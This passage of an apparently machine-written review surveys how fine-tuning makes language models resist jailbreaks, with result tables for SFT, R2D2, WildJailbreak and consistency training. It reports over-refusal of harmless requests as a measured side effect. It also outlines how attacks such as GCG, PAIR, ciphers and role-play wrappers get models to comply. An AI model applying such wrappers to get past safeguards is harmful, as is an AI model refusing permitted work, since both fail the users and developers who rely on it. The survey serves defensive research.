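| Llama, SFT | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.455 | 0.239 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.157 | 0.488 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 0.637 | 0.728 | 0.748 | 0.417 | 0.091 |
| Qwen, SFT | 0.090 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.505 | 0.339 |
| Qwen, DPO | 0.157 | 0.397 | 0.345 | 0.397 | 0.165 |

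With SFT, scores for all three legible disguises fell sharply on both models, but CodeAttack scores rose and the models refused far more harmless questions.

PAIR's success rate fell by nine tenths in Chua and colleagues' experiment, but only from 80% to 69% on Llama after Zhang and colleagues' SFT. One likely reason is the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues showed their model 100 refusals four times each, or 400 refusal examples, which made up about 9% of their data. Chua and colleagues trained for 4,000 steps with 24 examples per step, half of them harmful, or 48,000 refusal examples.

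The two papers also tested their models differently. Zhang and colleagues ran PAIR afresh against each model, so the attacker could search for prompts that still worked. Chua and colleagues reused prompts from earlier attacks, which are easier to withstand. The test requests, judges and scales differed, and so did the baselines. Zhang and colleagues compared SFT with a model fine-tuned on ordinary dialogues, and such fine-tuning can itself weaken safety, while Chua and colleagues compared SFT with the released model.

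### How much of the gain is a lower threshold

Heavy refusal training can reduce jailbreaks without teaching a model anything about wrappers. In the toy rule with *a* = 3, *b* = −2 and *c* = 1.5, a wrapped harmful request scores 1, so the model answers it. If training only lowers the threshold *c* to 0.5, the model refuses that request even though *b* has not changed. It also refuses a harmless question that sounds alarming enough to score 0.75.

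An ablation by Chua and colleagues suggests that part of the robustness came with the extra refusals. They added a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour on benign prompts. On Llama, XSTest refusals fell from 0.239 to 0.065, below the original model's rate, but the PAIR score rose from 0.047 to 0.180 and the PAP score from 0.037 to 0.130. Both scores were still well below the original model's 0.470 and 0.655, so much of the robustness remained without the extra refusals.

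The share of refusals in the data matters even when training includes the disguise itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that a simple grammatical change to a harmful request often defeated refusal training. As a remedy, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests, each with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests with 20 attempts each. They kept the refusals fixed and varied the amount of ordinary conversation:

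| Refusals as a share of the data | Attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The remedy worked, but at a 5% share the model already refused about seven times as many borderline requests as before. Those requests did not have the grammatical change, so the figures don't show how the model would treat a history student who asks a harmless question in the changed form.

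### Starting from a model without safety training

The Zhang and Chua teams both started with released chat models, which the developers may already have trained on jailbreaks. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, avoided this by starting with the base versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta had not yet trained to be assistants. They used SFT on plain harmful requests and ordinary instructions, with a small set (800 harmful, 2,500 ordinary) and a large one (5,000 harmful, 30,000 ordinary). The table gives attack success rates.

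| Test | 8B, small set | 8B, large set | 70B, small set | 70B, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts collected from users | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Grammatical rewrite | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

These models learned to refuse plain requests, but wrappers still worked on them. Training on more data made the user-written jailbreaks more successful. The larger training set had twelve times as many ordinary instructions, so the models may have become better at following instructions, including those in the wrapper. That would fit the competing objectives explanation, as would the higher success rates on the 70-billion-parameter model.

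Wang and colleagues argue that the models had the knowledge to refuse but did not use it. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the 8-billion-parameter model and counted an attack as successful only if every answer was harmful. By this measure, success on the user-written jailbreaks fell from 45.5% to 5%. The test is lenient, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would refuse at least once in 64 tries on about 96% of prompts.

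In their other, more informative experiment, they kept the plain requests but replaced the short refusals with answers in which the model reasons step by step, rates the safety of its reasoning and then refuses based on that rating. With the large set, this cut the success rate of the user-written jailbreaks on the 8-billion-parameter model from 45.5% to 4.0%, and that of the persuasive rewrites from 92% to 44%. So the form of the target answer can matter a great deal even when the prompts stay the same.

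In a smaller run, these jailbreaks succeeded 30.0% of the time against a model trained only to reason before answering, about as often as against one trained on short refusals (31.5%). In one example, the reasoning model identified the request as harmful but complied because the prompt had asked for a second character's reply. The success rate fell to 11.0% when training added self-assessment and to 4.5% when the answer also had to follow from that assessment. Wang and colleagues measured usefulness mainly on coding, mathematics and tool-use tasks, which would not reveal whether the model had started refusing harmless role play.

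### Encodings and the missing cell

For SFT, the evidence on encodings is thin but mostly negative. CodeAttack scores rose on both of Chua and colleagues' models. Zhang and colleagues tried DRA, an attack that disguises the request so that the model has to reconstruct it. SFT raised the attack's success rate from 75% to 81% on Llama and lowered it from 76% to 73% on Mistral. Learning to refuse harmful English sentences apparently gives a model little practice at recognizing harmful requests it has to piece together.

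Methods that suppress the harmful answer did better here. Safe Unlearning cut DRA's success rate to 7% on Llama and 14% on Mistral. When Zou and colleagues translated harmful requests into six languages, including Zulu and Guarani, Circuit Breakers cut the success rate from 19.3% to 3.5% on Llama 3 and from 34.1% to 7.3% on Mistral. DPO, which also penalizes the harmful answer, more than halved the CodeAttack score on Llama but barely changed it on Qwen. In all these tests the model had to reply in readable language or code, and training on plain harmful answers might not prevent harmful replies in cipher.

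These results don't show which cue a model learned. A low attack success rate could mean that the model recognizes the request inside the wrapper, that it stops when its own answer turns harmful, or that it refuses more of everything. XSTest helps check for the last possibility, but its questions are plain, so it would miss a model that refuses or produces gibberish whenever a prompt looks unusual. Putting 100 harmless requests inside Zhang and colleagues' ten jailbreak prompts would reveal such a model.

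## Experiments that train on wrapped requests and test on new wrappers

If plain refusals don't reliably protect a model against wrappers, a developer can put wrapped requests into the training data. This is adversarial training, and with written attacks it works as a loop:

1. Take harmful requests that the model refuses when a user makes them plainly.
2. Have a person, a search algorithm or another language model wrap them, and keep the versions that the model answers.
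3. Pair each of those with a refusal, mix in ordinary conversation, and train the model on the result.
4. Attack the new model and return to step 2 with whatever still works.

A model trained on wrapped requests usually does well on wrappers like the ones it has seen. The harder test uses held-out wrappers, which are types that were absent from training. A film-script wrapper with a new plot is hardly a new type if the training data already included that script template.

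A low attack success rate on held-out wrappers could simply mean that the model refuses anything that looks like a wrapper, so these tests also need wrapped benign requests.

### Training on a single attack

*HarmBench* (2024), the paper behind the requests of that name, included an early attempt called R2D2. Its training attack was GCG, which adds a string of characters, usually gibberish, to the request. GCG edits the string piece by piece to make an affirmative reply more likely. That takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and updates them as the model changes. Each of the 500 training steps takes eight prompts from the pool, improves their strings with five rounds of GCG and trains the model on them:

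$$L = -\log\big(1 - P(\text{affirmative reply} \mid \text{prompt})\big) - \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt}) + L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term makes the affirmative reply less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third preserves ordinary conversation. R2D2 therefore partly targets the answer, as Safe Unlearning does.

The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which comes from the same base model but had no R2D2 training. TAP is an automated attack similar to PAIR, and AutoDAN evolves new prompts from human-written jailbreaks. These are attack success rates:

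| Attack | Zephyr | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAP (persuasive rewrites) | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

Zephyr answered most plain requests, so much of the improvement came from learning to refuse at all. But the gains varied greatly by attack. R2D2 stopped nearly all the human-written jailbreaks, which insert the request into a template, even though it had trained only on gibberish wrappers. It barely reduced the success of PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request itself.

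One reading is that the model learned to recognize a harmful request in its original words, whatever surrounds it, but not once it is reworded. PAIR and TAP also adapt to the model under attack, but that can't fully explain their success. When *HarmBench* reused TAP prompts written against another model, 66.8% of them still worked. If this reading is right, the result favours targeting the request, since training on one odd kind of added text protected the model against quite different kinds, but it also shows that a model can learn to recognize a request only in its original wording.

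R2D2 worked less well on requests that refer to an accompanying text, such as a person's profile. The model still answered 48.0% of these without a template and 36.2% inside human-written templates. The lower rate with templates might mean that training also made the model more likely to refuse unusual prompts. *HarmBench* used MT-Bench to measure the training's side effects on ordinary conversation. R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10, and a comparable Mistral chat model scored 6.5.

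### Many wrappers, with harmless requests inside some of them

*HarmBench* concluded that training may need to include several diverse attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* took its attacks from real conversations with chatbots. Its researchers read about 200 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled known tactics and described new ones in about 16,850 such prompts.

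WildJailbreak made its wrapped harmful prompts by having a language model rewrite plain requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each prompt. Filters removed results that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful content. Each remaining prompt kept the refusal written for its plain version. The same process turned harmless requests into wrapped benign prompts, each with a helpful answer as its target.

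WildJailbreak's test wrappers come from the same generator as its training data. But the ablations, which leave out parts of the training data, also test the model on DAN, a set of jailbreak templates written by people. In the table below, the first two columns show how often the model answered harmful requests, and the last shows how often it refused wrapped benign ones.

| Safety data added | WildJailbreak wrappers | DAN wrappers | Wrapped benign: refused |
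|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful and plain benign | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Wrapped harmful | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Plain harmful and wrapped harmful | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Wrapped harmful and wrapped benign | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on wrapped harmful prompts alone almost eliminated successful attacks with familiar wrappers, but it did no better than training on plain prompts against DAN attacks, which came from another source. Adding wrapped benign prompts, which the model learned to answer, cut DAN's success rate from 44.3% to 16.0%.

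The toy rule suggests that without wrapped benign prompts in training, the model can learn to refuse anything in the generator's style, which DAN doesn't share. Adding those prompts forces the model to base refusals on what the user is asking for, which it can still do when the wrapper changes. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference, because adding plain harmful prompts to the wrapped harmful ones lowered the DAN figure only to 36.7%.

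This result still comes from one test set and apparently one training run per row. The pattern did not appear on JailbreakTrigger, a set of simpler templates. There, the model trained on wrapped harmful prompts refused 80.5% of prompts, and the model also trained on wrapped benign prompts refused 80.0%. The DAN wrappers may not be wholly new either, since WildJailbreak's tactics came from chat logs where users could have tried the same ones.

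A small amount of safety data had a noticeable effect. In a separate experiment, 2,000 safety examples brought a large improvement, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples, to respond correctly more than 95% of the time across harmful and benign prompts.

### Training on the prompts that beat the model most often

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) looked for the most useful examples in WildJailbreak. The researchers gave 5,000 wrapped harmful prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, collected 64 answers to each, and had three judge models vote on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and harmless answers. They used one of the model's own harmless answers to each prompt as the training target, so nobody had to write refusals.

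They then trained the model on the half of these prompts that had drawn harmful answers most often. In another version, they alternated the same prompts with an equal number of wrapped benign prompts, each with one of the model's own helpful answers as the target.

| Training | Wrapped harmful: answered harmfully | Wrapped benign: refused | Plain benign: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
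| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful prompts and wrapped benign | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts and wrapped benign | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

When trained on harmful prompts alone, the model came to refuse five in six harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It also refused about a third of plain harmless requests, so it had become more cautious in general. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data undid much of this but raised attack success by three percentage points. A 3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. Its refusal rate on wrapped harmless prompts rose from 14.3% to 90.0% with harmful prompts alone, and was 66.2% with the wrapped harmless prompts added.

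The last row looks better next to a control model that had the same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts. The control refused 30.5% of wrapped benign requests and gave harmful answers to 13.6% of wrapped harmful ones. Training on random harmful prompts and wrapped benign ones therefore made the model safer than the control without making it refuse more of these benign requests. Training on the hardest prompts made the model safer still, but it also refused more requests needlessly. Those prompts may contain the most elaborate wrappers, which would make the model more likely to use the wrapper as a cue to refuse.

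A model trained on the full WildJailbreak data set refused only 1.6% of wrapped benign prompts, compared with 49.0% and 30.0% in *Self-Mined Hardness*. But *WildTeaming at Scale* started from a model without safety training and used 50,000 wrapped benign prompts, while *Self-Mined Hardness* started from a chat model that already refused many such prompts and used about 1,200. The experiments also used different judges.

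The main results don't test transfer to new wrappers, because the training and test prompts come from the same data set. On wrapped harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, a separate collection, the released model's attack success rate was 3.2%. It fell to 0.3% after training on the hardest harmful prompts alone, but only to 2.9% when training included wrapped benign prompts. The control model's rate was 5.0%, so the mixed training may have helped slightly more than the drop from 3.2% to 2.9% suggests. Unlike in the DAN results, the benign prompts did not help against attacks from another source.

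### Responding to wrappers as they appear

A developer could also respond quickly to new wrappers after seeing them, rather than try to anticipate them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with a guard model that screens prompts before they reach the main model. For each of six attack strategies, they took one successful example and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it for other harmful requests. They trained the guard on these imitations and on ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

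The attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on variants that the guard had not seen. One strategy, for example, hid the request in a table or a piece of code during training and in an unfinished paragraph during testing. Another used a letter-shifting cipher or numeric character codes during training and Morse code during testing. Without the imitations, the attack success rate across familiar and new variants was about 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of imitations.

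Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that block matching prompts, which is about as pure a wrapper detector as one could build. The patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but lost much more of their effect on the new variants than the trained guard did. The guard had apparently learned something broader than the wording of the examples.

All the test variants used strategies the guard had trained on, so the 93.6% doesn't show how it would handle a new one. Peng and colleagues kept the rate of needless refusals low, but they measured it on WildChat prompts that had passed filters for inappropriate content. The guard had trained on prompts from the same source, and few of the test prompts would look like jailbreaks, so a guard could have passed this test even if it blocked every harmless puzzle in Morse code.

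Reacting to the wrapper is more reasonable for a guard than for the main model, because a developer can remove or retrain the guard when a wrapper becomes common among honest users. But someone has to notice each new attack first, so, as Peng and colleagues point out, the approach is better suited to harms that build up over many conversations than to those where a single answer could be catastrophic.

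### Whether new wrappers recombine old tactics

Training on wrappers would look more promising if new wrappers were mostly made of old parts. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (October 2025) proposed that they are, and it is the strongest case for targeting wrappers. Its researchers automatically extracted manipulation skills from 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. They then compressed the skills with dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of basic skills that can be mixed, a few at a time, to approximate each original skill. A language model wrote a readable description of each basic skill.

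They found that mixtures of a few earlier skills described later attacks well, and that the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills. They then trained models on many combinations of skills instead of complete known attacks. This made the models more robust to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, while over-refusal stayed low. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more data alone did not.

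This would partly answer the objection that nobody can list every wrapper. A developer still couldn't train on every combination, but might not need to if a model trained on the basic skills can handle new combinations.

A larger dictionary can describe more of almost anything, so describing a later attack well doesn't prove that the attack exploits the same weakness as earlier ones. A model could also resist new attacks by learning to distrust the skills themselves, including ones that honest writers use, such as setting up a fictional scene.

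Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested a related idea. They trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning without showing it any jailbreak templates. Its reward for each rewritten request was a product:

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The bypass score is zero if the target model refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the answer is. The intent score measures whether the answer still serves the original request, so an attacker that makes the request harmless gets no reward. Markasserithodi and colleagues expected the attacker to discover on its own framings such as fiction, personas and academic research, and they argue that quite different attacks share these framings.

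They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse about 800 successful rewrites. Reinforcement learning worked poorly at first because the model complied with nearly every attempt, so there were few refusals to reward. After reinforcement learning, the model refused 48% of the rewrites. The researchers then sampled many more answers and used the best refusals for supervised fine-tuning, along with plain harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones.

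On five attacks absent from training, the average harmfulness score fell by 43.2%. An otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not show this transfer, which supports training on varied attacks. The drop was largest on AutoDAN, PAP and TAP, and only 20% to 28% on PAIR. Reused PAIR prompts written against another model never succeeded, so PAIR probably works by adapting its prompts to the model it attacks. Hand-written persona templates still worked 27.8% of the time, although role play is among the most familiar wrappers. Harmfulness scores for requests translated into languages with little training data rose slightly on one of the two test sets, from 0.040 to 0.115.

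The model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it refused more harmless XSTest questions, mainly those involving fiction and role play. Its MT-Bench score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, so probably very few of them were harmless requests in wrappers. As in the WildJailbreak ablations, the model seems to have learned partly to refuse based on the wrapper.

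With some methods, the choice of training attack may matter little. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, instead of using ordinary refusal training. A model trained this way on only plain harmful requests blocked 96.4% of attacks on average. The average was 98.3% with only human-written jailbreaks, 97.2% with only GCG and 96.6% with all three. Over-refusal was between 10% and 11.5% in all four cases. Wrapped examples improved blocking by at most 1.9 percentage points, so the difficulty of transferring to new wrappers may come partly from how ordinary fine-tuning uses examples.

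### How much the choice of safety data matters

All these studies compare attack success rates, but two models with the same rate can fail on different prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, looked at which prompts succeed. They took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, three from separate pretraining runs on each of 25 choices of pretraining data. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 wrapped harmful prompts and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

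A correlation of 1 between two models would mean that the prompts' success rates rise and fall together perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. In another experiment, they replaced the safety data for some models with an equal number of examples from other public sources.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the training examples after pretraining | 0.984 |
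| Pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and pretraining data | 0.779 |
| Safety data | 0.558 |
| Safety data and pretraining run | 0.470 |

The title refers to the drop from 0.984 to 0.811. Repeating the same pretraining and safety training on the same data gives a model with noticeably different weak points. Changing the safety data had a larger effect, even though both sets contained the same number of refusals to harmful prompts. The last two rows come from three pretraining runs on one data set, so they cover a narrower range of cases than the other rows.

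The original safety data included about 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The replacement data included HH-RLHF, in which *WildTeaming at Scale* had found 1.8 jailbreak tactics per prompt, compared with 6.3 in jailbreaks from chat logs. The two sets of models had remaining weak points that were less alike than they should have been if safety training had taught both a general ability to recognize harmful requests inside wrappers. This fits the idea that wrapper training protects best against wrappers like those in its data and does little against others.

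The low correlation doesn't prove this, because the two sets also differed in their harmful requests and refusal style, and only the original trained the model to refuse some benign prompts. About 2,000 of the 3,212 test prompts came from WildJailbreak's test set. Leaving out the WildJailbreak training data removed those wrappers from training, so the overall correlation probably exaggerates the effect on unrelated wrappers. The figures also describe which prompts succeed, so the correlation could stay high even if a model became safer or less safe on every prompt.

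The other 1,212 prompts placed 300 harmful requests in 91 human-written templates, which allowed a check on the toy rule. Chang and colleagues estimated each template's overall strength and each request's difficulty, and subtracted both. If the effects of wrappers and requests simply added up, only noise would remain. But the remainders correlated at 0.946 between models from the same pretraining run, and at 0.421 between models from different runs on the same data. A template can therefore work well with one request and badly with another, in a way that depends on the pretraining run. A real model has no single weight for "film script", so a developer who trains on that wrapper with one set of requests can't assume the wrapper will fail with all others.

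Lists of the most dangerous wrappers also go out of date. Of the 91 templates, the same one was most successful in 67% of comparisons when only the order of the later training examples changed, but in 27% when the pretraining run changed. Methods that search for the current model's failures, such as *Self-Mined Hardness*, can repeat the search for each new model, whereas a fixed list may concentrate on the previous model's weak points.

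Chang and colleagues tested no models larger than 1 billion parameters, which is far smaller than those in common use, and larger models might learn a more general response to wrappers. They did find similar differences between pretraining runs at 150 and 300 million parameters. Their automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a correction based on human labels lowered this to 27.8%. In the researchers' own labels for four of the models, those from the same pretraining run still had more similar weak points than those from different runs.

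## Training for the same response with and without the wrapper

When developers train a model to refuse wrapped requests, the model may learn to refuse because of the wrapper. In consistency training, the developer records the model's own response to a plain request, then trains the model to respond the same way when the request comes in a wrapper. If the model declines to write a phishing email when asked directly, that refusal becomes the target response when the same request is framed as a film script.

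In the toy rule, a perfectly consistent model would have *b* = 0, because the wrapper would not change the score. How close training gets to *b* = 0 depends on which pairs of prompts it uses and how it compares the two responses.

### Matching outputs or matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried two versions of this training. One, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), compares outputs. Other researchers had developed it to reduce biases such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The model first answers the plain prompt with its current weights. A single pass of supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to give that answer to the wrapped prompt.

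BCT uses the ordinary SFT loss and differs only in the source of the answers. This helps when a developer changes its policy on what to refuse, because BCT generates new answers from the updated model, whereas training on stored refusals would keep reinforcing the old policy.

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares what happens inside the model as it reads the two prompts:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \text{average over } t, l \text{ of } \big\lVert h_{t,l}^{\text{new}}(\text{wrapped}) - h_{t,l}^{\text{old}}(\text{plain}) \big\rVert^2$$

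Here *h* is the list of activations at layer *l* for token *t*, which is a word or part of a word. "New" refers to the model in training and "old" to a fixed copy of the original. The loss falls as the new model's activations on the wrapped prompt approach the old model's activations on the plain one. ACT uses only prompts, so it doesn't train the model on written refusals.

Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by copying activations from a plain prompt into the model's run on the wrapped version. They used multiple-choice questions in which the prompt suggested a wrong answer. The small Gemma 2 2B model normally avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Copying activations at one layer raised this to 65%, and copying them at every layer raised it to 86%, so they made ACT match activations at every layer.

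ACT can't compare every token, because the wrapped prompt contains text that the plain one lacks. When Irpan and colleagues tried to train on all positions, the model's behaviour diverged. They then restricted the loss to the longest sequence of tokens that both prompts end with. That sequence can include the whole request if the wrapper comes before it. When the wrapper adds text after the request, the sequence may be little more than the marker that ends every prompt, so ACT should be weaker against such wrappers, although in practice it still gave some protection.

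### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The training requests came from HarmBench. Irpan and colleagues wrapped each one in several ways, including role play, added prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of otherwise harmless requests. They paired each plain prompt with a wrapped version and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain prompt and answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model.

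They tested the models on harmful requests from ClearHarm, using a mix of familiar and new jailbreaks, and on jailbreak attempts from the WildGuardTest collection. In the table, the first two columns show attack success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the last two show how many harmless prompts the model answered. The wrapped harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak.

| Training | ClearHarm | WildGuardTest | XSTest: answered | Wrapped benign: answered |
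|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| SFT on an older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT cut the attack success rate to 5.7%, and the model still answered 75.5% of harmless prompts. With ACT, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time and the model answered 88.3% of harmless prompts. Combining the two gave 6.6% and 75.7%, about the same as BCT alone. Each figure is an average over two test sets.

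The last column shows that the model refused about 27% of wrapped benign prompts after BCT, up from 2%. This suggests that BCT did not simply teach the model to disregard wrappers, since it would then still answer nearly all of these prompts. Refusals probably rose because every pair kept by the filter has a refusal as its target, so the training data contains no wrapped benign prompts.

A developer using consistency training could easily include wrapped harmless requests as well, with the model's own answers to the plain versions as targets. Irpan and colleagues left out data meant to prevent over-refusal so that they could compare the methods in isolation, and they expected a better data mix to solve over-refusal. The results for WildJailbreak's four kinds of data make that plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

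The benign test sets are small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. The 95% confidence interval for BCT's 73.1% runs from 64.4% to 81.7%, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain. The drop was much smaller on Gemma 2 27B, where BCT cut ClearHarm attack success from 71.3% to 3.5% and the model still answered 90.5% of wrapped benign prompts, compared with 93.3% before.

The bottom row of the table makes it less clear how much consistency itself contributed. For that row, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. This protected the model somewhat less than BCT but preserved more of its answers to wrapped benign prompts. Much of BCT's effect on jailbreaks may therefore come from training on wrapped requests paired with refusals, whichever model wrote the refusals. Using answers from the current model mattered more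 for sycophancy, where training on responses from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT left it at 89.1%.

After ACT, Gemini more often stayed in character while avoiding the harmful details, whereas BCT led to more flat refusals. Staying in character without those details is close to the ideal reply to the film-script prompt in the opening example. The over-refusal tests don't measure the value of this difference, because they record whether the model refused but not how good its answer was.

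### Equal answers with different activations

A model could answer both prompts the same way because it ignores the wrapper, or because it detects the wrapper and compensates for it. To see whether BCT and ACT have the same effect, Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. BCT made the answers more alike but moved the activations for the two prompts further apart. ACT kept the activations close but barely lowered BCT's loss.

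This suggests that the model learns to compensate for the wrapper rather than ignore it, at least under BCT. That is a reason for caution, since a correction learned for familiar wrappers may not work on held-out ones. But the experiment used prompts designed to cause sycophancy, and BCT might affect the processing of jailbreaks differently.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in the same model, again with sycophancy prompts. The paper measured how each training method shifted the model's activations. ACT and two related methods produced similar shifts. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs in some parts of the network and pointed the opposite way in deeper layers.

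Their jailbreak results are less encouraging for BCT. They trained five open models on pairs built from WildJailbreak and tested each on three sets of harmful prompts. Attack success rose in ten of the fifteen cases. The table shows the ClearHarm results for BCT and for attention consistency training, a new method that matches how much weight the model gives each earlier token as it reads.

| Model | Before training | BCT | Attention consistency |
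|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 61% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 51% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 34% | 30% |

Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so changes of a few points mean little. Still, BCT did nothing for Gemma 3 27B here, though it had cut attack success on that model from 76.4% to 11.0% in Irpan and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that, after filtering, Gautam and colleagues had only 65 to 175 plain requests per model, each with four wrapped versions. They also used the same number of training steps for every model, while Irpan and colleagues searched for a good learning rate. BCT evidently depends on such choices. Attention consistency did better on both Gemma models but made Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything, considerably less safe.

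### Correcting answers the model writes itself

In BCT, the model copies a recorded answer. Han and colleagues argue that this leads it to memorize surface features of the training examples. Their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), has the model write its own answers throughout training and corrects them.

The method uses two copies of the model. The student reads the wrapped prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the plain prompt and rates how probable it finds each token of the student's answer. Training then reduces the difference

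$$\delta_t = \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid \text{wrapped}, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid \text{plain}, y_{<t})$$

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *y*<ₜ is the answer up to that point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student begins its reply to the film-script prompt with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 0.6. The teacher, which sees a plain request for a phishing email, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001. The difference is log 600, or about 6.4, so training makes "Sure" much less likely. If the student happens to begin with "Sorry", at a probability of 0.05 against the teacher's 0.8, the difference is about −2.8 and training makes "Sorry" more likely.

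Summing these differences over each answer and averaging over many answers gives the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's. It is zero only when the two would respond identically.

"On-policy" means that the current version of the student model generates the training text. If the student starts making a new kind of mistake, that mistake appears in its answers and the teacher's ratings penalize it. Most of the correction probably falls on the opening words, though. Once an answer has begun by agreeing to help, the teacher may also predict that help will follow, since models without special training often continue a harmful reply that someone else has started.

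### An attacker trained against each model

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT on three models. A fixed set of jailbreaks for unseen requests succeeded 32% to 38% of the time on the original models, at most 4.1% of the time after BCT, and at most 1.1% of the time after OPCT.

They then used an adaptive attack, training a separate 7-billion-parameter attacker against each defended model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for eliciting harmful answers. In testing, the attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts at each of 83 unseen requests, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table also gives scores on three ability tests: GPQA (difficult science questions), MATH-500 and IFEval (following exact instructions).

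| Model and training | Adaptive attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
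| gpt-oss-20b, original | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

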